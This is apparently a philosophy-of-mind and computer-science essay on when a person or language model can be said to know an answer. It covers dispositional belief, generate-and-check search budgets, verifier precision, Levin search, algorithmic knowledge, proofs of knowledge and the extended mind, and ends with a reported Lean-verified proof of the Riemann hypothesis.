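Elga and Rayo doubt that any simple principle connects access with belief. As a guide, they use the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's idea that a belief goes with a cluster of dispositions that ordinary people regard as typical of it. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will look there when they want one, offer beer to a thirsty guest, and be surprised to find none. A person counts as having the belief if the access table predicts enough of these dispositions.

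By this standard, people who miss the MT puzzle still know how "dreamt" is spelled. They write the word correctly, notice misspellings and agree at once when someone mentions its last two letters. They fail only when they have to find the word from its ending. The person who has not yet checked 83 × 97 has almost none of the relevant dispositions, and would not be surprised to hear that 8,051 is prime. Jack is harder to classify. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* argues that there are in-between cases, in which it is not quite right to say either that a person has a belief or that they lack it. Someone who can agree with an answer but do nothing else with it seems to be another in-between case, with a weaker claim to belief than Jack has.

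Critics question whether belief should be explained in terms of dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold that beliefs are relations to structured representations in the mind. On that view, Jack presumably has the belief but has trouble retrieving it. Egan (2021), in *Comments on Elga and Rayo*, worries that an access table could become a complicated description of behaviour that explains nothing, since some pairing of situations and information will match whatever a person does. Elga and Rayo answer that the situations must be broad enough to give a reasonably systematic description. Jack's first row meets this requirement because it predicts what he will do with letters, parcels and introductions. A row for a single wording of a yes-or-no question predicts very little else, so a person who recognizes an answer only in that wording has a weak claim to know it.

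### Having a belief and being ready to form one

Elga and Rayo's list of dispositions does not show whether an answer was stored or computed. They deliberately leave open what goes on inside a person, so that even very different creatures can have the same information. But a lightning calculator, who computes each product, can behave almost exactly like someone who has memorized the multiplication table up to 100 × 100.

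In 1994, Robert Audi distinguished dispositional beliefs from dispositions to believe, as Palermos explains in *Epistemic presentism* (2018). A dispositional belief is one that a person already holds but is not thinking about, and can retrieve from memory. Someone with only a disposition to believe something must still form the belief, through a process such as inference. Jack's belief about Beatrice Ogden is dispositional, while a person who can multiply is merely disposed to believe that 83 × 97 is 8,051.

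Audi's distinction also casts doubt on the "I knew that already" test. If people infer from the spelling of "dreamt" that it ends in MT only when someone mentions it, they previously had only a disposition to believe it, and would be slightly wrong to say they already knew it. In everyday speech, we seem to credit people with knowing whatever follows from their beliefs in a step too short to notice. This is harmless for the last two letters of a word, but it doesn't settle whether someone already knows the conclusion of a proof with fifty such steps.

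Palermos goes further than Audi and considers denying that dispositional beliefs exist. On this view, people know only what is before their minds at the moment, and everything in memory is a disposition to believe, so nobody knows an answer before recalling or recognizing it. The proposal responds to a problem raised by the case of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook as others rely on memory. If his notes count as beliefs because they play the same role as memories, people may also count as knowing every number in a phone directory they can search. Denying dispositional beliefs avoids this, but it has the implausible consequence that a person who can say without hesitation what they had for breakfast did not know it five seconds before being asked.

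### How a fragment can still know too much

Bjerring and Tang argue that access tables do not solve the problem of logical omniscience. Elga and Rayo had pointed out that a single probability function cannot respect all obvious inferences without respecting non-obvious ones as well. If $s_1$ obviously implies $s_2$, and $s_2$ obviously implies $s_3$, a reasonable person should have

$$P(s_1) \le P(s_2) \le P(s_3)$$

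The person then automatically respects the inference from $s_1$ to $s_3$, and the same holds for a chain of a thousand steps. Elga and Rayo tried to avoid this by giving each situation its own probability function. Bjerring and Tang reply that the same problem arises within each situation. Suppose a person in one situation is certain of some premises and of a general rule of inference. Every possible world that fits these certainties also contains everything the rule yields, so the person is certain of that too. Someone with the rules of arithmetic in mind would be certain that 83 × 97 is 8,051 before multiplying anything.

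Elga and Rayo could reply that no fragment ever contains both the premises and the rule, but that makes it hard to explain how ordinary people manage even easy inferences, such as concluding from "it is raining" and "if it rains, the match is off" that the match is off. They could also say that a person can know a rule in general and fail to see that it applies to a particular case. That does happen with complicated formulas, but Bjerring and Tang consider people who fully understand each sentence, and they see no reason why these people should miss a simple application. A third possible reply is that the conclusion has not yet come to the person's attention. Bjerring and Tang find this implausible when the person is already attending to every part of it.

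Their objection is strong against rows made of possible worlds, the version Elga and Rayo prefer. Schwarz similarly objects that people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight, and that no fragmentation model Schwarz knows of explains this. The objection is weaker against the point about Jack. *Fragmentation and information access* explicitly leaves open whether to fill the rows with possible worlds or with finer-grained contents that can tell one necessary truth from another. Either way, "can act on it" has to mean "can act on it in some situation". The finer-grained version loses the tidy theory of information, though, and still needs an account of which inferences a person will manage.

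*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* proposes looking for that account in how a system processes its representations. It defines access without mentioning fragments: a system has access to a piece of information, under certain conditions and for a certain behaviour, if under those conditions it would produce the behaviour when the information holds and not otherwise.

The paper describes a machine that tries to transform one logical formula into another by applying a rule. If it succeeds before time runs out, it reports that the first implies the second. Otherwise, it stops without a report. The machine may confirm that $s_1$ implies $s_2$ and that $s_2$ implies $s_3$, but run out of time before getting from $s_1$ to $s_3$. Having the rule is not enough to make it certain of a conclusion, so Bjerring and Tang's objection does not apply. With more time, it would complete the longer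 inference without any new premise or rule. How much time to allow before an answer counts as available is a separate question.

This approach can distinguish retrieving from calculating because it describes what happens inside the system, but it is far from a theory of knowledge. The paper does not specify how many situations or behaviours a belief requires, though it acknowledges that requiring all of them would be too demanding. It also stipulates how its machines work, whereas an account of people would need evidence about how human minds process information. The approach keeps Elga and Rayo's main idea, since it defines access relative to the conditions and behaviour in question.

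### Knowing one answer rather than another

Recognition also depends on the wrong answers that come with the right one. A person who picks Paris over London as the capital of France might hesitate between Paris and Lyon. Schaffer (2004), in *From Contextualism to Contrastivism*, argues that knowledge itself depends on the alternatives in this way, because to know something is always to know that one thing is the case rather than another. On this view, if Mikey can tell Coke from Sprite but not from Pepsi, he knows that his drink is Coke rather than Sprite, but not that it is Coke rather than Pepsi.

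Schaffer compares inquiry to a series of multiple-choice questions and measures progress by which of them a person can answer. So someone who picks Paris over London knows that the capital is Paris rather than London, but shouldn't be credited with knowing more than that. The contrast can also concern different parts of the same fact. A detective who finds Mary's fingerprints may know that Mary rather than Peter stole the bicycle, without knowing that she stole the bicycle rather than the wagon.

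In *Contrastivism rather than Something Else?*, Baumann (2008) objects that this account is implausible for many cases of knowledge and puts too few limits on what can serve as the contrast. If anything can serve, a person who has barely heard of France might know that its capital is Paris rather than a banana.

Contrasts alone do not explain the difference between recognizing an answer and producing it. Jack could presumably pick Beatrice Ogden's name out of any list, however similar the other names, but he cannot come up with it. A person who can divide can rule out every wrong candidate for a factor of 8,051, but before starting knows nothing in particular about the right ones. Audi's distinction is still needed to describe where a person's verdict comes from, because Schaffer's account describes only how much the verdict rules out.

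### Models that recognize answers

When GPT 5.4 accepts the right score of an old basketball game, it cannot have calculated the score. If the verdict draws on stored information, and not just on clues about which scores are plausible, the model resembles Jack, because it has access to the information when someone proposes a score and much less when someone asks for it. Whether it knows the score depends on what else it can do with the information, such as answer the question in reverse or use the score in an argument. In Schaffer's terms, Davidson and colleagues' models may have known that Hoibalbali cures Axzazari disease rather than malaria, but not that Hoibalbali rather than another remedy cures Axzazari disease. After an update, they knew the new answer rather than the old one when producing an answer, but not when judging one. The Volvo B58 is a weaker case, because only the probe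 ranked all the answers correctly. Part of a system can carry information that the whole system never acts on. If no question gets the model to act on what the probe found, it is generous to call that information "hidden knowledge", because the model contains it without having access to it.

Recognizing a mathematical answer, by contrast, usually gives no reason to say that a model knew the answer beforehand. Pythia-1B could rank tours on graphs it had never seen, so it must have used a general skill rather than stored tours. The same is true of a model that checks a new Sudoku grid or multiplies two unfamiliar primes. These models can tell whether a solution is right, and perhaps know how to check one. Well-known problems are less clear, because a model may remember a published answer and only appear to check it. Changing the numbers in the problem would help to distinguish the two, since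 a general method would still work but a memorized answer would no longer fit.

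## How much search may count

Generate-and-check search, which produces candidates until one passes a check, sometimes lets a model reach an answer it has never stored. If every answer a system can reach this way counts as known, a pocket calculator knows the factors of every number, because it can multiply. A loop that feeds it one pair of smaller numbers after another will find the factors of 8,051 almost at once, and those of any 270-digit number eventually. By the same rule, a program that checks proofs knows every theorem that has a proof.

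Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, recounts a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel considered this kind of search. A computer can find out whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols by checking all $2^n$ strings of zeros and ones. This always works, but when $n$ is 1,000, the stars will have burned out long before the search ends. Gödel saw that the interesting question was whether a machine could do it much faster.

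Language models are in the same position as the calculator. Unless the sampling program excludes unlikely tokens, a model gives every possible answer some probability, however small, so with enough samples it will write the correct answer to any question, including one about next year's lottery numbers. There must therefore be some limit on how much search can count towards knowing an answer, but it is hard to say what kind.

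### Levin's universal search

A theorem from 1973 makes it difficult to avoid a limit on search by requiring a good method instead of blind trial and error. Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems* covers search problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring, Sudoku and finding short proofs. It states that each such problem has an algorithm that no other can beat by more than a constant factor, apart from a small amount of added time.

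The algorithm does not look for answers directly. It runs every possible program and tests whatever each one puts out. Suppose that programs are strings of bits, written so that none is the beginning of another. In round $k$, the algorithm runs each program of length $l$ (up to $k$) for $2^{k-l}$ steps, so a program that is one bit longer gets half the time. The shares $2^{-l}$ add up to at most one, so round $k$ takes at most $2^k$ steps. If some program of length $l$ finds the answer and passes the test within $t$ steps, it succeeds in the first round in which $2^{k-l}$ is at least $t$. Adding up all the rounds until then gives

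$$\text{total steps} < 4 \cdot 2^{l} \cdot t$$

ignoring the cost of switching between programs. The factor $4 \cdot 2^l$ depends on the length of the best program but not on the size of the question.

Anyone who can check answers to a problem already has a nearly optimal method for finding them. *the best algorithm ever* (Sheffield, 2023) applies this to factoring and notes that if any program can factor in polynomial time, Levin's program can too. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 showed that some method solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, so Levin's program had been such a method all along, at least for formulas that have a solution. Nobody could have known this, and it would be absurd to say that Levin knew in 1973 how to solve 3-SAT quickly.

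The constant factor in Levin's algorithm can be enormous. For a program of only 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, it is larger than 10³⁰¹. But a rule against large factors would not be enough. Hutter's *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes a relative of Levin's algorithm that spends part of its time searching for proofs that programs are correct and fast. It takes at most five times as long as the fastest program with such a proof, plus extra terms that matter less as the questions grow but can still be far too large for a question of ordinary size. A useful test of knowledge therefore has to limit the actual number of steps or samples, not just how fast that number grows.

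### Why a limit on samples is not enough

Counting an answer as known if it appears among a model's first million samples ignores the problem of picking it out. Suppose one sample in a million is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and one wrong answer in a thousand. It will then accept about a thousand wrong answers along with the right one, so the user has a much shorter list but still doesn't know which answer is correct. Ten million samples would yield about ten right answers and ten thousand wrong ones, which is the same ratio.

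With $p$ for the generator's accuracy and $\tau$ and $\varphi$ for the verifier's true and false positive rates, most accepted answers are right only if $p\tau > (1-p)\varphi$. For a verifier that never rejects a correct answer, $\tau$ is 1 and the condition becomes

$$\varphi < \frac{p}{1-p} \approx p \quad \text{when } p \text{ is small}$$

For most accepted answers to be right, the false positive rate has to be below roughly the rate of correct answers. In the example, it would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million, and for nine in ten accepted answers to be right, to about one in nine million. Showing that a verifier is this strict takes a lot of testing. If it makes no mistakes on $n$ wrong answers, we can be 95 percent confident only that its false positive rate is below about $3/n$, so showing a rate below one in a million takes a test on about three million wrong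 answers. Checking factors by multiplying them avoids this problem because it never accepts a wrong pair.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write programs until one passed the standard tests for a task, then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether that program was correct. However many attempts a model gets, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of its passing programs that are correct. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but failed the hidden ones, so some of these models, even with unlimited attempts, could not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model.

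Stroebl and colleagues also gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong one that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves. Tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard, and on hard tasks a program that passes is more likely to have passed by luck. When the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one, the best number for a weak model could be zero. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so these figures depend on the tests as much as on the models. The ceiling does not depend on the models' age, because it follows from the definition of precision.

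The condition can be much easier to meet if the verifier checks each step rather than the complete solution. Balcan and colleagues prove that with step-by-step checking, the rate of wrong solutions depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong steps, while rejecting a right step mostly just means another attempt. A generator that gets each of twenty steps right half the time writes about one correct solution in a million, so a verifier of complete solutions would need a false positive rate about that low. If the verifier instead checks each step, accepting every right one and a fraction $\varphi$ of wrong ones, an accepted step is right with probability $1/(1+\varphi)$. The whole solution is then right with probability $1/(1+\varphi)^{20}$, which is above one half as long as $\varphi$ is below 3.5 percent. Whether a generator is useful can therefore depend on where the checks come, which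 the number of samples does not show.

### What an agent's own procedure can compute

Computer scientists have built limits on computation into formal definitions of knowledge. The standard definition relies on possible worlds, so it makes every agent logically omniscient. In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, called this implicit knowledge and set a second kind beside it. They describe an agent by an algorithm $A$ and some data $d$. The agent has algorithmic knowledge of a fact $f$ if

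$$A(f, d) = \text{Yes}$$

The algorithm can also answer "No", meaning that the agent does not know $f$, or "?", meaning that the algorithm cannot work out whether the agent knows $f$. An algorithm is sound if its "Yes" and "No" answers are always right. Halpern and colleagues say that a "Yes" from an unsound algorithm amounts only to belief.

Halpern and colleagues count only the algorithm that the agent would use at that moment, because the existence of a suitable algorithm is not enough. If one program always answers "Yes" and another always answers "No", one of them is right about any yes-or-no question. Anybody can run both, but an agent that doesn't know which to use has learned nothing. This is part of why Levin's program fails as a source of knowledge. It contains the best method for every problem but also countless bad ones, and it must run them to find out which is which.

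The model limits search by requiring the algorithm to finish within one round, the basic unit of time. An agent must spread a longer computation over several rounds and does not know the result until the end. Someone who intercepts an encrypted message has implicit knowledge of its contents, since the message determines them, but has algorithmic knowledge of them only with the key.

On this account, anyone who can multiply has algorithmic knowledge that 83 × 97 = 8,051 even before anybody proposes the equation, because their algorithm outputs "Yes" when given it. This conflicts with the ordinary judgment that such a person has yet to learn the factors of 8,051. But for the statement "8,051 has a factor between 2 and 85", the algorithm has to find 83 itself, and whether it can do so depends on how many divisions fit into a round. So the definition limits the work per question but still counts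 ready recognition of a computed answer as knowledge. As with an access table, one has to specify the question as well as the fact.

Halpern and colleagues assume algorithms that always give the same verdict in the same state. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) extends the definition to algorithms that use chance and may err. In one example, Bob tests whether a coin has two heads by tossing it, and answers "Yes" if it lands heads. More tosses make the test more reliable, but Halpern and Pucella point out that even a highly reliable "Yes" may not make the fact likely, because that also depends on how likely it was beforehand. If one coin in a million has two heads and Bob requires ten heads in a row, about a thousand fair coins will pass for each two-headed one, just as wrong answers pass in the example of the model with a million samples. Bob would need about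 twenty tosses before a coin that passed was as likely to be two-headed as fair.

They also consider an eavesdropper who guesses encryption keys at random. If the messages use only one of $M$ possible keys and the eavesdropper makes $r$ guesses, the chance of algorithmic knowledge of a message is below $1 - e^{-2r/M}$. For a trillion guesses at a 128-bit key, this is less than one in 10²⁶. The analysis thus gives a probability of knowing the message for each number of guesses, rather than a yes or no answer.

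### Secrets that an extractor can obtain

Cryptographers need a definition of knowledge for practical tasks, such as letting Alice log in to a computer only if she knows a secret number, without making her reveal it. The computer, acting as verifier, sends her questions that are easy to answer with the secret and hard to answer without it. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea of such a proof of knowledge in the 1980s but did not define it formally.

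Bellare and Goldreich (1992), in *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge*, supplied a definition that others widely adopted. A machine that convinces the verifier knows the secret in the sense that another program, the extractor, can obtain the secret by using the machine. The extractor may return the machine to an earlier point in the conversation and ask a different question. Let $p(x)$ now be the chance that the machine convinces the verifier on input $x$, whose length is $|x|$. Whenever $p(x)$ is greater than the knowledge error $\kappa(x)$, the extractor must succeed within

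$$\text{expected number of steps} \le \frac{|x|^c}{p(x) - \kappa(x)}$$

for some constant $c$. The knowledge error is the chance that the verifier accepts even though the machine does not know the secret.

Their main example uses two graphs, $G_1$ and $G_2$, that differ only in how their points are numbered. The secret is the renumbering that turns $G_1$ into $G_2$. The machine shuffles the numbers of $G_1$ to make a third graph, $H$, and shows it to the verifier. The verifier picks $G_1$ or $G_2$ at random, and the machine must show how to renumber that graph to get $H$. A machine without the secret can prepare for only one of the two requests, so it passes half the time, and the knowledge error is 1/2. A machine that passes more often must sometimes be able to answer both requests for the same $H$. The extractor gets one answer, rewinds the machine to just after it showed $H$, and makes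 the other request. Applying the renumbering from $G_1$ to $H$ and then reversing the one from $G_2$ to $H$ gives the secret.

A machine that always passes has $p(x) = 1$, and the bound is $2|x|^c$ steps. The bound is twice that for a machine that passes 75 percent of the time, and fifty times that for one that passes 51 percent of the time. At 50 percent the definition guarantees nothing, because luck alone could explain the result. Repeating the test lowers the knowledge error, which after twenty repetitions is close to $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million.

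Earlier definitions had required nothing of machines that rarely convince the verifier. Bellare and Goldreich instead give the extractor more time as the machine's success becomes rarer, so they do not need a cutoff between machines that know and machines that don't. Generate-and-check search with an exact checker also takes longer as success becomes rarer. If a model writes the right answer with probability $p$, an extractor that samples until the check succeeds needs $1/p$ samples on average. The answers that Gekhman and colleagues' models never wrote in 1,000 attempts would take a very long time to extract this way, even where a probe ranked them first.

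The definition does not limit how much search a machine may do. Bellare and Goldreich count each reply from the machine as a single step for the extractor, however long the reply takes. A machine that spends a century finding the secret by trial and error before replying therefore passes as easily as one that has the secret in memory. They intended this because they wanted the definition to cover machines with unlimited computing power too. Halevi and Micali (1998), in *More on Proofs of Knowledge*, proposed a stricter definition, in which the time the machine spends on a proof must be comparable to the time it spends when someone extracts the secret. This rules out cases where extracting the secret would take far more work than proving knowledge of it, but it doesn't require the machine to have had the secret before the test.

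The definition is informative only when the secret is hard to find without the machine's help. An extractor can find the factors of 8,051 on its own, so it would "obtain" them from any machine, even one that does nothing.

### One limit or a scale

Aaronson discusses a similar example from Robert Stalnaker, in which most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 is 1,591 but would struggle to name the prime factors of 1,591. Aaronson suggests that knowing such things means having an algorithm for a whole family of questions and being able to use it in a reasonable amount of time. People have a fast method for multiplying but not for factoring, so they can know the product without knowing the factors.

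Aaronson draws the line for "reasonable" between polynomial and exponential time. This line is less arbitrary than it looks, because it stays in the same place when most details of the computer change. The mathematician Alan Cobham also showed in 1965 that a few rules for building functions out of simpler ones, which don't mention computers or running times, yield exactly the functions computable in polynomial time. The line also explains how mathematicians use the word "known". In 2011 the largest known prime was $2^{43112609} - 1$. The next prime after it exists, and a program could find it, yet nobody called it known. Aaronson's explanation is that we have a fast way to write out the digits of the first number, but no method for the second that anyone can prove is fast.

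This line can't be applied to single questions, as Aaronson acknowledges. Perfect play in chess on an ordinary board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps. Because that number is fixed, it is officially polynomial, and anyone who knows the rules would count as knowing the best first move. A single question also belongs to many families, some harder than others. It is hard to tell whether a large number is composite, but easy if it ends in 0, so whether someone knows that 432,150 is composite depends on whether they notice the last digit. Similarly, 8,051 is hard to factor when treated as an arbitrary number, but easy when treated as the difference between two squares.

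For single questions, it is more informative to state a search budget. One can say that a system knows an answer at budget $B$, to a given standard of reliability, if it returns the right answer at least that often when it may use $B$ samples or steps. It has to return one answer, not a list that contains the right one somewhere. Suppose a generator is right once in a thousand attempts and the user takes the first answer that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the chance of ending up with the right one is as follows:

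| Verifier's false positive rate | 1 sample | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |

If the standard is 90 percent, the system with the exact verifier knows the answer at 10,000 samples but not at 1,000. The other two systems do not know it at any budget. Tying knowledge to a budget removes the absurdity about the calculator. The calculator knows the factors of 8,051 at a budget of a few dozen divisions, but it knows those of a 270-digit number only at a budget nobody could supply.

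The budget has to include everything the search uses, such as thinking and the verifier's computation, and also the size of the program. Aaronson describes an imaginary table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation of realistic length. Looking up a reply might take few steps, but the table would not fit in the observable universe.

A single limit for all purposes is hard to defend, since nothing important happens between the twenty-third division and the twenty-fourth. This is much less of a problem for a statement that includes its search budget, because it doesn't draw a line. When people need a line, their purpose usually determines it. An examiner allows two hours. A bank choosing an encryption key considers how much computing a thief could afford, which changes as computers get cheaper. The extremes are clear even without a sharp boundary. Aaronson compares the gap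 between feasible and infeasible computation to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible book of that length.

A more serious objection is that a system can find an answer on a small budget without having known it. Aaronson observes that most people have probably seen that 91 is composite, but may need a while to remember it. They have probably never seen that 83,190 is composite, yet they agree at once when asked. If a low budget were enough for knowledge, they would have a better claim to know the second fact than the first. A budget measures how much work it takes to get an answer, whether the system stored the answer or computes it quickly. "I knew that already" usually means that the answer was stored. If a language model can find an answer within ten samples, that is therefore good evidence of what a user can get from it, but weak evidence that the answer was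 there before the user asked.

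## Who supplies the knowledge in generate-and-check search

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof until it reached the right number. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans stopped tapping when the questioner unintentionally changed posture, and that he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Each tap produced a new candidate answer, which the questioner checked.

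Every generate-and-check search needs someone or something to propose answers, check them, and decide what to try and when to stop. A search budget combines the work of all three, so it doesn't show which of them found the answer. A user who keeps asking a language model the same question until the reply looks right is doing the checking, perhaps without noticing. Pfungst's remedy of having someone who doesn't know the answer ask the questions still works.

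### How much a yes or no can contribute

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both replies are equally likely, and no yes-or-no answer provides more than that on average. Suppose someone who cannot do the division knows only that the smallest prime factor of 8,051 is one of the 24 primes below 90. Since $\log_2 24$ is about 4.6, this person may need five answers. Five are enough if a model can answer questions such as "Is the smallest prime factor of 8,051 below 50?" The answer is no, which leaves nine primes. Answers of no to "below 70?", "below 75?" and "below 80?" leave 83 and 89, and a yes to "below 85?" leaves 83.

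A model that can only check finished products, such as 83 × 97, gives much less information per answer. If all 24 primes are equally likely, asking about one of them yields a quarter of a bit on average, because the answer is nearly always no. The search may take 23 questions instead of five. For a 270-digit product of two 135-digit primes, about 450 "below" questions would find the smaller factor, while someone proposing one prime at a time would have more than 10¹³² to try.

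The rule holds even when the first guess is right. A single yes settles the matter if the first question is about 83, but a questioner guessing at random would start there only once in 24 times. A questioner who had some reason to start with 83 supplied part of the information. Likewise, if someone's first proposed factors for a 270-digit number turned out to be right, nobody would credit the model that multiplied them.

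Computer scientists call a problem self-reducible if anyone who can find out whether a solution exists can also build one by asking the same question about smaller versions of the problem. 3-SAT is an example. One first asks whether the formula has a solution. If it does, one sets the first variable to true and asks whether the simplified formula still has one. If it doesn't, the variable must be false. Repeating this for a hundred variables takes 101 questions in total, although there are more than 10³⁰ possible assignments. Not every yes-or-no question helps like this. Fast tests can establish that a large number is composite without revealing any of its factors, so a model that only recognizes composite numbers cannot help anyone find them.

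A long chain of questions also needs very reliable answers. If a model answers each question correctly 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, it gets all 450 right only about 1 percent of the time. Multiplication would still reveal that the final answer was wrong.

A questioner who follows a fixed halving rule contributes a method, but all the information about the particular answer comes from the model's replies. A model that gave the right five replies about 8,051 would have supplied the factor 83 without writing it.

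### Five ways to divide the work

| Case | Who proposes answers | Who checks them | Who runs the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model is right one time in five and picks out the right answer | The model | The model | A sampling program |
| A model checks random strings | A random generator | The model | A sampling program |
| Unit tests or a proof checker test a model's answers | The model | Another program | A sampling program or the model |
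| A model confirms a person's answer | The person | The model | The person |
| A model searches in its thinking | The model | The model | The model |

A blind guess at the answer to an AIME problem is right once in a thousand times, so finding the answer takes about 10 bits. A model that is right one time in five is 200 times as likely to be right as a blind guess, so its guesses supply 7.6 of those bits. If it then judges every sampled answer correctly, its judgments supply the other 2.3. The sampling program only repeats the question, so all the information about the problem comes from the model. Since a few samples are enough, it is reasonable to say that the model can find the answer.

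If the proposals are random numbers, the model's verdicts have to supply all 10 bits, and the search takes up to a thousand checks, which is still feasible. But if the answer is a string of 20 letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ candidates, too many for anyone to check. The model would recognize the answer if it came up, but it has no better claim to know it than the calculator has to know the factors of a 270-digit number.

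Counting bits leaves out the reasons for believing an answer. Suppose that exactly one string of 1,000 bits proves a theorem, and that a model writes it once in a thousand attempts. The model has then supplied about 990 of the bits, and a proof checker supplies the other ten. But if the model cannot distinguish its good attempts from its bad ones, each attempt is only a guess until the checker runs. The idea for the proof still comes from the model, because a proof checker applies the same rules to every theorem and contains nothing about this one. But somebody who knows what a program should do has to write its unit tests, so some of the knowledge in a program that passes them comes from that person.

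When a person proposes the answer, the model may contribute little information but still give the person a reason to believe it. For example, if a user half remembers a basketball score, a model that reliably accepts only correct scores can confirm it. Davidson and colleagues call this the search-engine lens and contrast it with a self-improvement lens, in which the model has to judge its own proposals. Success with users' proposals does not guarantee success with the model's own. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, a probe gave a high ranking to some correct answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, but the ranking was useful only because the researchers had added those answers to the list.

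Given only the question, a model can find a factor of 8,051 by trying one prime after another in its thinking until it reaches 83. This is the clearest case of a model finding something out for itself. But an outside program could have the same model make the same proposals and checks in separate requests. It would be strange if the credit for finding the factor depended on whether the trials took place in one reply or across many.

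### Outside aids as parts of a mind

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened in the head, it also counts as thinking when part of it happens outside. In the computer game Tetris, turning a falling piece with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether the piece will fit. Scrabble players carry out a generate-and-check search when they shuffle their tiles until a word occurs to them, and Clark and Chalmers regard the shuffling as part of the player's thought. By that standard, a program that repeatedly samples a model is as much a part of solving the problem as a loop in the model's thinking.

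Having a belief takes more than taking part in a process. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address of the Museum of Modern Art in his notebook, while Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers hold that both believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they consulted anything. They name four features of Otto's case that support this:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it would be relevant.
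2. The information is available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They think it arguable whether the fourth is necessary.

A candidate in a generate-and-check search lacks the third feature, because a system that automatically endorsed its candidates would not need a verifier. A newly found answer also lacks the fourth, past endorsement. Clark and Chalmers are also reluctant to ascribe a belief to someone who struggles to retrieve the information and only sometimes succeeds, and a model that produces an answer once in a thousand attempts is in that position at best. So even this generous view of the mind gives no reason to say that a system believed the answer before the search. The view is more favourable to counting the verifier as part of the mind.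 A programmer who always runs the tests, gets the result at once and never questions it has a tool with the first three features. A stranger who proposes one answer to a model is more like a guidebook that Otto consults once, which Clark and Chalmers would be much less inclined to count as part of Otto's mind.

These are conditions for belief, and knowledge requires more. Clark and Chalmers describe a twin of Otto who wrote down the wrong street and so has a false belief. A model that accepted every answer its users proposed would always meet the endorsement condition but would gain no knowledge by doing so. Whether a search ends in knowledge also depends on how reliable the verifier is.

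Critics deny that the mind extends this far. Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, joke that on this view a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. Nerves are coupled to the muscles they control without being parts of them. Adams and Aizawa say that a theory has to specify what makes a process cognitive, and propose that cognition involves content that does not come from convention, unlike the meaning of a stop sign. By that criterion, a proof checker would be a tool however often someone used it. They admit that psychology has no established account of what makes a process cognitive. Piredda (2017), who defends the extended mind, notes in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that Adams and Aizawa accept it as a logical possibility. Their criterion is hard to apply to a language model, because people dispute whether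 anything inside the model has a meaning of its own or only one borrowed from the people who wrote its training text.

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler gives Otto a twin, Ingo, who shares the notebook and trusts it equally. If the notebook holds Otto's beliefs, it also holds Ingo's, so their minds overlap. By the same reasoning, the minds of everyone who relies on one proof checker would overlap. Gertler also imagines Elsa, whose thoughts a demon controls. The demon is always present, its messages need no decoding, and Elsa cannot help endorsing them, yet it seems to be an outside force, not part of her mind. Gertler concludes that, strictly speaking, only what is before the mind at the moment belongs to it. This excludes Inga's memory as well as Otto's notebook, which is a serious drawback, similar to that of Palermos's proposal.

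The dispute over where a mind ends matters less for dividing credit between a model and a proof checker. Even if the checker is only a tool, the model proposed the proof and the checker supplied the grounds for trusting it.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Claude did most of the searching, in a direction Alpöge chose. By Alpöge's account, that direction was to combine two ideas that already fitted together in a simpler setting, and Claude then took the work much further, with dozens of steps that astonished Alpöge.

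Lean checked the proof, which has 17 million lines of code and meets four criteria, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. The other two criteria concern whether the theorem Lean checked is really the Riemann hypothesis, which Lean cannot judge. Experts in number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers then put that statement in a separate file and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

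Lean's final verdict on a finished proof is a single bit, so it can have supplied hardly any of the content of 17 million lines. Lean may have contributed more earlier, because an error message that points to a faulty line carries more information than a simple rejection.

Mathematicians could know that the Riemann hypothesis is true before they could understand why. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second checker found no errors in about 1.5 million declarations. Rubinstein is also writing an explanation for human readers with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long and reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others, none of which it proves outright.

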